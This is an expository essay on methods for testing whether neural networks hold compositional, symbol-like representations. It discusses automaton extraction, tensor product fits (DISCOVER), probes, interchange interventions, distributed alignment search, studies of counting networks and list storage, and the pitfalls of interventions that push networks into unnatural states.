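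John Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that this kind of extraction can produce illusory finite-state descriptions. A made-up network shows part of the problem. Its hidden state is a single number between 0 and 1. When it reads a 0, it halves the number, and when it reads a 1, it halves the number and adds one half. An observer who divides the range into halves gets a two-state machine that remembers the last symbol. Quarters give a four-state machine that remembers the last two symbols, and eighths give an eight-state machine that remembers the last three. All these machines are accurate, and nothing in the network gives a reason to prefer one over the others.

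Kolen also worried about networks that amplify small differences, in which two hidden states in the same cell can lead to different cells a few steps later. An observer who follows only one path out of each cell will draw a machine that does not match the network's behaviour. Kolen and Pollack (1995) extended the argument in *The Observers' Paradox*, showing that changing the method of observation can alter both how many states a system seems to have and what class of grammar its behaviour seems to require. Later proofs of non-uniqueness raise a similar worry about other kinds of description.

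The merging step in Giles and colleagues' procedure partly addresses this. If the made-up network only has to output whether the last symbol was a 1, merging reduces all the machines to the same two states. But the final machine then depends on the network's outputs rather than its hidden states, so it is closer to a summary of the network's behaviour than to a finding about what is inside it.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) made better use of this fact in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*. They used Dana Angluin's learning algorithm, which builds an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question: whether the network accepts a particular string, and whether the current automaton accepts the same strings as the network. The first can be answered by running the network. Since answering the second by checking every string is impossible,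 they compared the automaton with a rough division of the hidden states into regions. When the two disagreed about a string, Weiss and colleagues ran the network on it. If the network's result differed from the automaton's, the algorithm revised the automaton. Otherwise, the division was too coarse at that point, and the algorithm refined it.

The observer's choice of grid matters much less here, because the algorithm uses the cuts only to find strings worth testing and revises them as it goes. The procedure also found strings that networks with perfect test scores got wrong. But it doesn't bring us much closer to compositional symbols. An automaton that stored three-letter lists would need a separate state for each of the 17,576 lists. The states for Q M Z and Q M U would just have unrelated labels, whereas a description of a compositional representation has to specify what the two states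 share.

### A formula for the hidden state

McCoy and colleagues use a method that tries to do this, called DISCOVER, which dates from a 2019 study of recurrent networks. It describes each hidden state E with one formula:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

Each f is the vector for a filler, each r is the vector for its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies the two. W is a matrix of weights that can stretch, rotate or compress the sum of these products, and b is a fixed vector added to the result.

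For example, let the letters be single numbers, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and let the roles be first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). Then C in first place is (3, 0), A in second place is (0, 1), and the list CA is their sum, (3, 1), in which the letters are easy to read. Now let W be the grid [[2, 1], [1, 1]]. It makes the new first number twice the old first plus the old second, and the new second number the sum of the two old numbers. With b = 0, CA becomes (7, 4), which no longer looks like a list of letters.

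The inverse of W still recovers both letters. It subtracts the second number from the first to get the first letter, and subtracts the first number from twice the second to get the second letter. From (7, 4), this gives 7 − 4 = 3 and 2 × 4 − 7 = 1, the original (3, 1).

One can also change a letter without decoding the vector. After W is applied, C in first place contributes (6, 3), and B would contribute (4, 2). Subtracting (6, 3) from (7, 4) and adding (4, 2) gives (5, 3), which the inverse of W maps to (2, 1), or BA.

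If the formula holds in the small case, the vector for CA minus the vector for CB plus the vector for BB must equal the vector for BA, because BB and CB differ only in having B instead of C in first place. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested sums like this on recurrent networks trained to copy or reverse sequences of six items. They did the arithmetic directly on the networks' hidden states, without fitting a formula. In 99.2% of cases, the predicted state was closer to the result than any other state in the test.

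### Which roles the letter networks use

To fit the formula to a network, McCoy and colleagues first choose the fillers and roles. They then adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's output is as close as possible to the network's hidden states. In the letter experiments, each filler and role vector had 20 numbers, so a product had 400, and W compressed the sum of the products to the 64 numbers of the hidden state. Finally, they replace the network's hidden state with the formula's vector and count how often the decoder still produces the whole list correctly.

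That last step makes the method stricter than a probe. In the network with a scrambled second copy, DISCOVER would also have to reproduce the scrambled half, because the decoder depends on it, but the formula could not.

The choice of roles is a hypothesis about how the network keeps track of position. McCoy and colleagues compared five schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles available |
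|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 6 |
| Right-to-left | 4th from last | 3rd from last | 2nd from last | last | 6 |
| Bidirectional (letters before, letters after) | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 | 21 |
| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | present | present | 1 |

They applied all five to four types of network: a GRU, a standard transformer, a simple feedforward network that takes in the whole list at once, and a transformer with a bottleneck that forces the decoder to work from a single vector. The standard transformer is a weaker test because it can keep one letter in each of its vectors and never has to combine them. Besides reversing lists, the networks learned to copy and interleave them. Interleaving takes letters alternately from the start and the end, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z.

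The bidirectional scheme was at least 99.98% accurate for all ten copies of the GRU that reversed lists. Its average accuracy was above 99% for eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3% for the other, the reversing transformer with a bottleneck. The bag-of-words scheme did badly on all twelve, as expected, because the tasks can't be done without information about order.

The weaker schemes are more informative. For the reversing GRUs, right-to-left roles did almost as well as bidirectional ones, while left-to-right roles did poorly. For copying networks, left-to-right roles mostly did better than right-to-left ones, and for most interleaving networks neither direction was enough alone. The left-to-right and right-to-left schemes have the same number of roles, so a difference in flexibility can't explain why one does better than the other. The scheme with 729 neighbour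 roles also never beat the one with 21 bidirectional roles.

McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort letters into alphabetical order, which makes the original order irrelevant. This time the bag-of-words scheme fitted all four types of network reasonably well, so the method can detect the absence of structure as well as its presence. The results were less clear than for the other tasks, though, because bidirectional roles still fitted most of the network types better than no roles. Those networks therefore kept some information about order that they didn't need. The neighbour roles fitted the GRU best, at 93.5%. Storing a letter's neighbours has no obvious use in sorting, and a scheme with so many roles may have absorbed details that the simpler ones missed.

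### What probes miss

Zhang and McCoy found that a linear probe can fail even when the formula fits almost perfectly. Their sequences had six items drawn from a vocabulary of twenty, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of trained probes for each position in the input:

| Position | Basic recurrent network, reversing | GRU, reversing | GRU, copying |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
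| 1 | 100% | 58.7% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 100% | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94.3% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |

The reversing GRU got every test sequence right, even though the probe's results suggest that it has only an imprecise record of the first item. Its decoder also got 99.96% of the sequences right when it received vectors from the formula.

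Changing the small example shows how this is possible. Let W compress the two numbers for a list into one by adding four times the first letter's number to the second's. CA becomes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13. Lists starting with A now fall between 5 and 7, those starting with B between 9 and 11, and those starting with C between 13 and 15, so a linear probe can identify the first letter. But lists ending in A are at 5, 9 and 13, with other lists between them. A linear probe on one number can only divide the number line into one stretch for each answer, so it can't separate the lists ending in A from the rest. A nonlinear decoder can, and the code still follows the formula exactly.

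Something similar may happen in the GRUs. The items that the probes read best are mostly those that the decoder has to produce first, as would be expected if the network stored them more prominently. Zhang and McCoy also calculated probes from the fitted formula by inverting it, with no further training. For the first item in the reversing GRU, the calculated probe scored 57.3%, very close to the trained one. The formula therefore predicted a failure as well as the successes, which is better evidence for it than another high score would have been.

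The formula can fit the hidden states less closely than the decoder's accuracy suggests. For the basic recurrent network that reversed sequences, it accounted for only about 83% of the variation in those states, although the decoder made no mistakes with the formula's vectors. The decoder doesn't need the remaining variation for this task.

### Editing a single constituent

Replacing the whole hidden state doesn't show that the network responds to each part separately. To test whether it does, McCoy and colleagues made the edit from the small example in real networks. Soulos and colleagues had introduced such edits in 2020, on networks trained on the SCAN commands. The edit comes entirely from the formula, whereas an interchange intervention copies part of the hidden state from another input.

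Accuracy was close to perfect for all three tasks in the feedforward networks, the GRUs and the transformers with a bottleneck. McCoy and colleagues left out the standard transformers, where changing one letter would have meant overwriting a whole vector.

These results support the causal claim, but they add less to the earlier ones than they seem to. An edited hidden state equals the formula's vector for the new list plus whatever the formula failed to capture about the old one. McCoy and colleagues had already shown that the decoder handles the formula's vectors. The edits show that the remainder from the old list doesn't disrupt the decoder, which rules out the possibility that the network keeps a second copy of each letter outside the formula and relies on that copy when the two disagree.

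### New pairs of letter and role

The formula could also fit a network that has no general way of combining letters and positions. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the formula can assign an unrelated vector to every pair, such as one for C in third place and another for C in fourth. To exclude this possibility, McCoy and colleagues withheld certain pairs while fitting the formula, then tested it on lists that contained them. In the lists used for fitting, A never appeared in first place, B never in second, and so on up to F in sixth, with a matching set of exclusions counted from the right. They also penalised the formula for using more dimensions than it needed. The networks had seen all these pairs in their own training, so the test concerns how they represent lists, not whether they can generalise.

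They compared the results with the best score possible for a formula that had learned nothing about the withheld pairs. Suppose a copying network receives A M C D Q W, and the withheld pairs are A in first position, C in third and D in fourth. The formula can place M, Q and W correctly, but it can arrange the other three letters in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, only one of them right. With n withheld pairs, the baseline is 1/n!, or 100% for one pair, 50% for two, about 17% for three and about 4% for four. A single withheld pair can be placed by elimination, so only lists with several provide much evidence that the formula works on new pairs.

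In eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, average accuracy on lists with several withheld pairs was well above this baseline, and in some it stayed close to 100%. The exception was the standard transformer that interleaved lists. Accuracy in some of the other combinations varied a lot between repetitions. In tuning runs with two withheld pairs, the penalty raised accuracy from 54% to 97% for the interleaving transformer with a bottleneck, and from 70% to 88% for the interleaving GRU. Without the penalty, the formulas in these two cases may have been close to memorising pairs.

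McCoy and colleagues checked the test on two networks whose inner workings they knew. One network's encoder followed the tensor product formula with random vectors, and the other's used a separate random vector for every pair of letter and position. They trained only the decoders, which learned to copy lists with over 99% accuracy. DISCOVER fitted both networks well when they withheld no pairs, but when they withheld some, it succeeded on the first network and failed completely on the second.

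The earlier high scores for the bidirectional scheme show that a network's hidden state is a sum of contributions from letters in positions, but a network that stored each letter-position pair separately would also have scored high. The evidence for reusable letters and positions comes mainly from the experiment with withheld pairs.

### The missing control

The two frozen encoders are the study's closest equivalent to an untrained control, but neither is an untrained version of the networks it investigates. McCoy and colleagues do not report fitting the formula to a GRU or a transformer with random weights.

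This leaves a gap for recurrent networks, because some of the structure may come from the design rather than from training. Suppose that at each step an untrained network only multiplies its old hidden state by a fixed weight matrix, A, and adds the new letter's vector multiplied by another, B. If the state starts at zero, then after Q M Z it is AAB(Q) + AB(M) + B(Z). The transformation applied to each letter depends only on the letter's distance from the end, so this is exactly a tensor product representation with right-to-left roles. A GRU with small random weights behaves roughly like this. DISCOVER might therefore fit an untrained GRU fairly well and might even pass the test on withheld pairs.

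Training probably still explains much of the fit. An untrained network of this kind would favour right-to-left roles whatever the task, whereas most of the copying networks favoured left-to-right ones. One could measure the effect of training by freezing an untrained GRU, training a decoder to read its hidden states, and repeating the whole analysis. Without that comparison, we don't know how much of the reversing GRUs' fit to the formula was learned.

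### Other limits of the method

The experimenter has to supply the role scheme, and a rich scheme can fit a network that uses a poorer one. For example, a bidirectional formula can fit a network that counts only from the left, because the count from the right can be ignored, so a good fit doesn't show that the network counts from both ends. McCoy and colleagues accept this because they want to establish that networks use some representation of this type, not which one. Finding out which would require simplifying the description until any further cut spoiled the fit. Soulos and colleagues use a method that finds the roles automatically, which removes one source of bias, but someone then has to work out what the roles mean.

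McCoy and colleagues point out that the other major ways to bind fillers to roles with vectors are all special cases of their formula once it includes W, so a good fit doesn't distinguish between them.

The formula also does not describe how a network arrives at its hidden state. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a GRU computes tensor products, and they compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow. This matters because the classical claim is partly about processing. Two networks could produce states that fit the same formula even if one used a general rule and the other used a collection of special cases.

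### Large language models

McCoy and colleagues also applied the method to large language models, most thoroughly to OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20b. While the model did arithmetic, logic, code and grammar tasks, they replaced its internal vectors for the variable part of the input at every layer. With roles designed for each task, average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. Edits to single parts worked 90.3% of the time on average. The formula also worked for withheld pairs in every task except arithmetic.

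### Does a filler survive the product?

The example illustrates Quilty-Dunn and colleagues' objection that items do not keep their identity in a tensor product. After W is applied, C contributes (6, 3) in first place and (3, 3) in second place. If a symbol must be the same internal item wherever it occurs, neither vector is the symbol C.

One possible reply is that the same filler vector goes into both products and that running the formula backwards recovers it from either. Zhang and McCoy's calculated probes, for example, use one set of filler vectors for all six positions and mostly do about as well as probes trained for each position separately. The withheld pairs also support this reply, since the formula could not predict the vector for C in third place unless the network encoded C there much as it does elsewhere.

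The reply shows that C contributes in a regular way, which is what a psychologist would need to predict a network's behaviour. It does not show that C exists as a separate item anywhere between the input and the output. The filler vector is part of the formula, and no one has found a stage at which the network uses that vector by itself. These networks have role-filler independence to a high degree if it requires only that a filler contribute in a regular way across roles, but not if the filler must be an unchanged physical item, and a better-fitting formula would not change that.

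### Exact symbols or approximate ones

McCoy and colleagues argue for limitivism, the view that networks only approximate symbol systems, partly on the grounds that their fits and edits usually but not always worked. This is weak evidence, because we would also expect imperfect results if the networks used exact symbols and the experimenters had guessed the roles slightly wrong.

McCoy and colleagues also trained separate decoders to reconstruct complex sentences from the vector that a language model produces at the final full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder recovered 71% of sentences from the model's own vectors but 96% from the formula's approximations of them, even though it was trained only on the model's own vectors. They infer that the model's vectors contain a noisy version of a structure that the formula makes exact.

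That may be right, but the formula has an unfair advantage. It receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore a word that the model's own vector has blurred or lost. The result is good evidence that the decoder relies on the structure in the formula. Its support for the idea of a limit is less clear, because the comparison doesn't show the model moving closer to exact symbols under any condition.

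McCoy and colleagues also suggest that the deviations could be useful, perhaps by letting networks combine strict rules with looser statistical knowledge. Experiments on the letter networks can't test this, because a short program could do all their tasks perfectly. A better test would use a task like forming the past tense of English verbs, where most items follow a rule and a few common ones break it. If the deviations are useful, they should be largest for the exceptions.

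### Compositional representations without generalisation

The findings with DISCOVER suggest that networks represent roles and fillers systematically. This seems to conflict with the tests of generalisation, in which networks trained on COGS often failed to interpret "hedgehog" as an object after seeing it only as a subject.

McCoy and colleagues propose that a network may develop compositional representations only for combinations it has encountered. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector for each word. Famously, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" came out close to the vector for "queen". Later researchers questioned this result, but it serves here only as an illustration. Word2vec is a table with an arbitrary entry for each word, and any pattern among the entries comes from training. If the text had never included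 "queen", training would not have moved its vector to the right place.

The same could be true of pairs of fillers and roles. DISCOVER's withheld pairs don't rule it out, because the networks themselves had trained on those pairs and could have learned suitable vectors for them. The test shows that the vectors for familiar combinations follow a common pattern, but a network can have such a pattern without a mechanism that extends it to new ones. SCAN may be an example, because the network's hidden state for "jump", which it had seen only on its own, was unlike those for the other verbs.

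If this explanation is correct, the encoding claim could be true of every list a network has trained on and still be little help in predicting how the network handles new ones. McCoy and colleagues offer the explanation only as a possibility, but one could test it with a small network. One would train a copying network on lists that never have C in third place, fit the formula to its hidden states, and use the formula to calculate the expected state for Q M C. If the network fails on Q M C but its decoder succeeds when given the calculated state, the encoder has failed to extend the pattern, as McCoy and colleagues suggest. If the decoder also fails on the calculated state, at least part of the problem is in how the network decodes its representations.

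## Changing internal states to test whether a network uses symbolic variables

Finding a variable in a network's hidden states does not show that the network uses it, as the scrambled second copy illustrated. McCoy and colleagues tested for use by editing single letters, but they first had to fit a formula to the hidden states. An interchange intervention needs no such formula. Researchers replace part of the hidden state for one input with the same part of the hidden state for another, then check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. If matching interventions on the network and the algorithm always have matching effects, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

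### Swapping one variable in the equality task

In the hierarchical equality task, a network sees two pairs of items and has to say whether the pairs show the same relation. The answer for A A B B is yes, because the items match in both pairs. It is also yes for A B C D, where neither pair matches, but no for A A B C. An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, S1 (do the first two items match?) and S2 (do the last two?), and answers yes if S1 and S2 are equal. To test whether a network works this way, a researcher can proceed as follows:

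1. Choose a base input, such as A A B C. In the algorithm, S1 is "same" and S2 is "different", so the answer is no.
2. Choose a source input, such as D E F F. Here S1 is "different" and S2 is "same", so the answer is again no.
3. In the algorithm, replace the base input's S1 with the source input's. Both variables are now "different", and the answer becomes yes.
4. Run the network on both inputs, and copy the part of the hidden state that is supposed to hold S1 from the source run into the base run.
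5. Let the network finish from the altered state, and see whether it also answers yes.

Without the swap, the network outputs no for both inputs. If the copied part held the final answer, the output would still be no after the swap, so a yes suggests that the part carries information about the first pair only. But the part might hold D and E themselves, which the network would compare later, rather than the result of comparing them. A single success is also weak evidence, because there are only two possible answers. If half of all pairs match, a swap with no effect would agree with the algorithm half the time, because the base and source inputs would have the same S1 that often.

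Copying values into the hidden state has an advantage over writing in numbers that researchers choose themselves. As Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) explain in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, the source input and the algorithm together determine what the copied values should mean.

### Learning which part to swap

The hard part is knowing what to copy, since a network may spread one variable over many units. Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and others introduced in 2023, learns this from examples. It rotates the hidden state, swaps a few of the rotated numbers, and rotates the result back:

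h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Q h_base + D Q h_source]

Here h_base and h_source are the hidden states for the two inputs, and Q is the rotation. D is a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the rotated numbers to swap, and I − D selects those to leave unchanged.

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, (x, y), and Q rotates it to (0.6x + 0.8y, −0.8x + 0.6y). The rotated numbers are S1 and S2, which are positive for "same" and negative for "different". Q turns the state for A A B C, (1.4, 0.2), into (1, −1), and the state for D E F F, (−1.4, −0.2), into (−1, 1). Replacing the first rotated number for A A B C with the one for D E F F gives (−1, −1), and rotating back gives (0.2, −1.4). This is the state for an input like A B C D, so the network answers yes.

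Copying one of the original numbers doesn't work. Copying the first number from D E F F changes the state to (−1.4, 0.2), which Q turns into (−0.68, 1.24). S1 changes to "different", but S2 changes to "same", and the answer is still no. Copying the second number changes neither sign.

To find Q, researchers freeze the network's weights and generate thousands of pairs of inputs. The algorithm supplies the answer the network should give after each swap, and training adjusts Q to make that answer more likely. Researchers then test Q on new pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of these tests in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

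### Networks that learn to count

*Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) applies this method to small networks that had to match quantities. The task comes from experiments with people whose language has no words for exact numbers. The network reads 1 to 20 items and then a trigger symbol, and has to produce the same number of response items followed by a stop symbol. The training data contains no labels for the quantities.

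Grant and colleagues withheld the quantities 4, 9, 14 and 17 from training but included them in the final tests. They trained five copies of each type of network per condition and analysed only those that got more than 99% of sequences right. Success on the withheld quantities requires only a small generalisation, because a network that reads five items in training has already passed through a count of four, and only stopping there is new.

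At least three programs would solve the task. For three items, they work like this:

| Program | While reading | While responding | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | Count goes 1, 2, 3 | Count goes 2, 1, 0 | Count is 0 |
| Up-Up | First count goes 1, 2, 3 | Second count goes 1, 2, 3 | The counts are equal |
| Recount | Keeps no running count | Adds 1 for every item read and −1 for every response, afresh at each step | The sum is 0 |

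Up-Down and Up-Up also need a "phase" variable, which records whether the trigger has appeared. Grant and colleagues call the third program "context distributed".

They used three versions of the task. In the multi-object version, the items to be counted come in three kinds and the response item is different from all of them. The single-object version has one kind of item to count and a different response item. In the same-object version, one symbol serves for both. With a rotation as the alignment map, the recurrent networks' interchange intervention accuracies were:

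| Network and variable | Multi-object | Single-object | Same-object |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GRU, Up-Down count | 94.6% | 90.8% | 37.0% |
| GRU, Up-Down phase | 93.7% | 88.9% | 37.3% |
| GRU, Up-Up first count | 48.1% | 60.6% | 25.0% |
| GRU, Up-Up second count | 41.7% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| LSTM, Up-Down count | 99.3% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
| LSTM, Up-Down phase | 99.1% | 99.1% | 95.0% |
| LSTM, Up-Up first count | 54.2% | 40.9% | 86.0% |
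| LSTM, Up-Up second count | 53.7% | 43.9% | 80.1% |

A test counts as a success only if the network produces every remaining response and the stop symbol correctly, so scores above 90% are strong evidence. When the response item differed from the items to be counted, both types of recurrent network had a count and a phase that the experimenters could change separately. In the multi-object GRUs, task accuracy and swap accuracy began to rise at about the same time and levelled off together. A network that first memorised separate answers and later merged them into one count would probably have shown a delay between the two.

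The same-object GRUs matched neither program. In the multi-object GRU that Grant and colleagues plotted, the hidden state moved along a line as the network read, jumped sideways at the trigger and moved back along a parallel line as the network responded. In a same-object GRU, the state jumped back to the start of the parallel line and moved forwards again, at a speed that depended on the quantity. The researchers wrote a fourth program to model this pattern, in which each response covers an equal fraction of a fixed distance, but it reached only 58.1%.

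Grant and colleagues then tried a looser alignment map, which can stretch and skew the hidden state as well as rotate it. Every score for Up-Down and Up-Up rose above 91%, even for the same-object GRUs. They suggest that both programs fit because the Up-Down count is the difference between the two Up-Up counts. That explains why a network with two counts would pass the tests for one, but not why a network with one count would pass the tests for two. A difference of 2 could come from five items read and three responses, or from three read and one response, and a network that kept only the difference could not distinguish these cases. The high scores therefore suggest that the hidden states also preserve the original quantity, or that the swaps have effects the network's normal states never produce. The looser map is poor at showing which program a network runs, although it doesn't make every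 program fit. With the fourth program, it reached 72.2% on a multi-object GRU and 89.4% on a same-object one.

### A graded count

Swaps in the multi-object GRUs failed more often when the counts were large, and when the base and source counts were far apart. People show similar effects when they compare numbers. If the network had a separate, exact symbol for each quantity, 17 should be as easy to swap as 3. Grant and colleagues therefore call the count "graded" or "symbol-like".

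However, uneven training could also produce this pattern. The network gets more training on small counts because it passes through them on the way to every large one, and the rotation was also trained on more small counts. Grant and colleagues mention both points but don't pursue them. Training the rotation on equal numbers of swaps at every count would remove the second explanation.

In an LSTM with only 20 units in its hidden state, the state moved in roughly equal steps, one per item, along the single dimension that the looser map assigned to the count. The phase had two clearly separate values, but during the response it also shifted somewhat with the count. Two of the network's units tracked the count closely, and an observer who only recorded activity might have taken them for the counter. When Grant and colleagues copied the values of both units from one sequence to another, the network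 behaved as predicted only 39.9% of the time, and its errors followed no clear pattern. The two units therefore aren't enough on their own to carry the count, though the network may still use them.

### Transformers that start again at every step

The two-layer transformers also solved the task, but without keeping a running count. Swaps based on the Up-Down count succeeded only 11–13% of the time. Training might simply have failed to find the right rotation, so Grant and colleagues also replaced the network's entire current hidden state after the first layer with one from another sequence. The output still followed the original sequence 96.4% of the time in the multi-object transformers that use rotary position encoding, a standard way of representing word order, and 94.9% of the time in transformers whose training sequences also contained blank items to ignore. If those hidden states had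 stored the count, replacing them would have changed when the network stopped.

This is because attention can carry a running total from one position to the next only once per layer, so a transformer needs roughly one layer for each step of the count. A two-layer transformer can't keep a running total up to 20, but it can recompute the answer from all the earlier items each time.

Grant and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer with no information about position, trained on a simplified version of the task. Attention takes a weighted average of contributions from earlier items. If the items read and the responses contribute in opposite directions, the average reaches zero when their contributions cancel. When the researchers added contributions to the calculation by hand, the stopping point moved as predicted every time.

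The transformers with rotary encoding are less clear-cut. When the experimenters swapped the value that the network assigned to a single item, +1 or −1, the multi-object versions behaved as predicted 80.0% of the time. They may have relied partly on where items stood in the sequence, which normally gives the quantity away. Blank items remove that clue, and according to the text of the study, networks trained with them scored 93.5%. (A table in the same study gives that figure for the same-object version.)

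All these networks answered almost perfectly, so no test of their outputs on this task would have distinguished the ones that count from the ones that recount, or shown that the GRUs change their method when the same symbol is used for both reading and responding.

The recurrent networks support the causal claim for two variables, a count and a phase. They provide less evidence about compositional symbols because the task, unlike representing a list, never requires a network to build a larger structure out of reusable parts.

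### Storing a list by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs to repeat lists of up to nine items drawn from 30 symbols. They varied the size of the hidden state from 48 to 1,024 numbers. The smallest networks repeated 95% of the test lists without error, those with 64 numbers repeated 97%, and the larger ones repeated essentially all of them.

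The researchers first expected to find a separate set of rotated dimensions for each position in the list. When this failed for the smaller networks, they tried a separate set for each pair of neighbouring items, which failed for the smallest networks. They then noticed that the small networks' gates, which control how much of each new item enters the hidden state, closed gradually as the list went on. This suggested that these networks use the same directions for every position and store later items at smaller magnitudes.

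The one-number code from the earlier discussion of probes, in which CA is 4 × 3 + 1 = 13, works the same way. A decoder identifies the dominant letter, C, subtracts its contribution of 12 and reads A from the remaining 1. Csordás and colleagues call such codes "onion representations" because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next. To replace an item, they add the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, multiplied by the scale for that position. In the one-number code, changing CA to BA means adding 4 × (2 − 3) = −4 to 13, which gives 9.

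The table shows how often each kind of intervention produced the intended list:

| What the intervention changes | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Dimensions for one position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Dimensions for neighbouring pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| An item at its position's magnitude | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

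If Csordás and colleagues had stopped after the first row, they might have wrongly concluded that the small networks have no separate variables for the items in a list. Ordinary probes would have led them to the same error. In networks whose hidden state had 64 numbers, both linear probes and more flexible ones failed to decode the list from the final hidden state, but probes that removed one item at a time succeeded.

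The last row also shows that an intervention can succeed without settling how a network stores the list. In the two largest networks, changing separate dimensions works nearly every time, but so does changing magnitudes, which assumes a different way of storing the list. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the magnitude intervention can imitate the large networks' gates, which close one group at a time. The magnitude intervention's success is better evidence in the small networks, where the alternatives fail.

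A magnitude code is evidence against the idea that every variable has its own directions in the hidden state, but not against tensor products. The scales for a position act as a role vector, and multiplying a symbol's vector by them, number by number, is a compressed form of the tensor product. The code does make the small networks less like a Classical machine. The same vector represents a symbol in every position, which is some of the reuse that symbols require, but the network has to remove the first three items before it can read the fourth. Csordás and colleagues accept that such a code suits repeating or reversing a list and would be no use for looking up items in an arbitrary order.

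### Removing the weights for one subroutine

Researchers can also change a network's weights instead of its hidden states. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to find the odd one out among four images, three of which followed a rule such as "one shape is inside the other and touching it". A network might have learned separate detectors for "inside" and "touching", or a single template for the combination.

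They froze a trained network, searched for a small subset of its weights that could detect "inside" while ignoring "touching", and then deleted that subset from the full network. If the network has separate detectors, the deletion should reduce accuracy more on images that depend on "inside" than on those that depend on "touching". If it has only a template, accuracy should fall equally on both. They ran the same kind of test on sentences, with rules about whether a subject and verb were singular or plural.

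Even the smallest of these networks, BERT-Small, had nearly 13 million weights available for deletion, and the larger of the two image networks had 71 million. Nearly all the networks scored above 99% on the original tasks. In all 16 combinations of network, task and subroutine, the subset of weights did significantly better on its own subroutine than on the other one. In 8 of the 16, deleting the subset affected the two subroutines significantly unequally.

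Deleting a subset of weights is more informative than finding one that performs a task, because a search through millions of random weights can also find such a subset. Lepori and colleagues found such subsets in untrained networks, but deleting them either reduced performance on everything to chance or, in BERT-Small, often damaged the wrong subroutine. Three of the patterns in the main image network did not differ significantly from those in random networks.

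This control is less strict than it seems. Lepori and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the most uneven damage on a validation set for each trained network, then reused them on the random networks instead of choosing the best settings for those. This gives the trained networks an advantage. Their account of one mixed result is also doubtful. They say that in networks trained on "number" and "touching", "touching" seems to occupy a small, separate subset of weights, while "number" is more spread out. But they counted between about 1 million and 8 million weights in the subsets for "touching", and fewer than 2 million in those for "number".

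The study gives reasonable evidence that some networks represent the two conditions of a rule separately. It doesn't test whether a detector still represents the same condition when it is used in other roles. A network with two detectors joined by a fixed "and" would pass the study's test, even if it could never use "inside" in a different rule.

### Swaps that work for the wrong reason

Distributed alignment search tries many rotations and keeps one that produces the predicted outputs, so it may find one that works by a route the network does not normally use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that Makelov and colleagues demonstrated a problem of this type in 2023. It involves a part of the hidden state that has no effect on the output and a dormant part, which could affect the output but never varies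 between inputs.

A made-up hidden state with two numbers shows how swapping values between states can mislead an experimenter. The first number is 1 or −1, depending on some variable, but the rest of the network ignores it. The output depends on the second number, which is always 0 in normal use. The experimenter rotates the state by 45 degrees, so that one new dimension is the sum of the two numbers and the other is their difference, each divided by √2. The experimenter then replaces the sum in a base state of (1, 0) with the sum from a source state of (−1, 0). Rotating back gives (0, −1). The second number is now −1, so the output changes. If it changes as the algorithm predicts, the experimenter will conclude that the network uses the variable stored in the first number, even though the network ignores that number.

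Grant, Han and colleagues show that interventions often push networks into states they never enter on their own. If a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on the edge, but copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside. They prove that repeated swaps will eventually produce states outside any region except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods on language models, including a version of distributed alignment search, and all three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

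Such a departure may be harmless. If the rest of the network responds only to whether a number is positive, changing that number from 2 to 5 makes no difference, even if 5 never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues illustrate a harmful departure with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. It adds up the activity of three units and answers A if the total is above zero. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The researchers added the average difference between the A and B states to the network's state for a B input. The total rose to 0.5 and the answer changed to A, as intended, but all of the 0.5 came from the third unit. The experiment would seem to confirm a theory of how the network recognises A, even though it changed the answer through a pathway that the network doesn't use to recognise natural A inputs.

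The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, the same altered state gives answer A in some contexts but makes the network output a third class, C, too easily. Normally a contextual signal must be at least 1 to produce C, but with the altered state any signal above 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only signals of 0.75 or less would not detect the problem.

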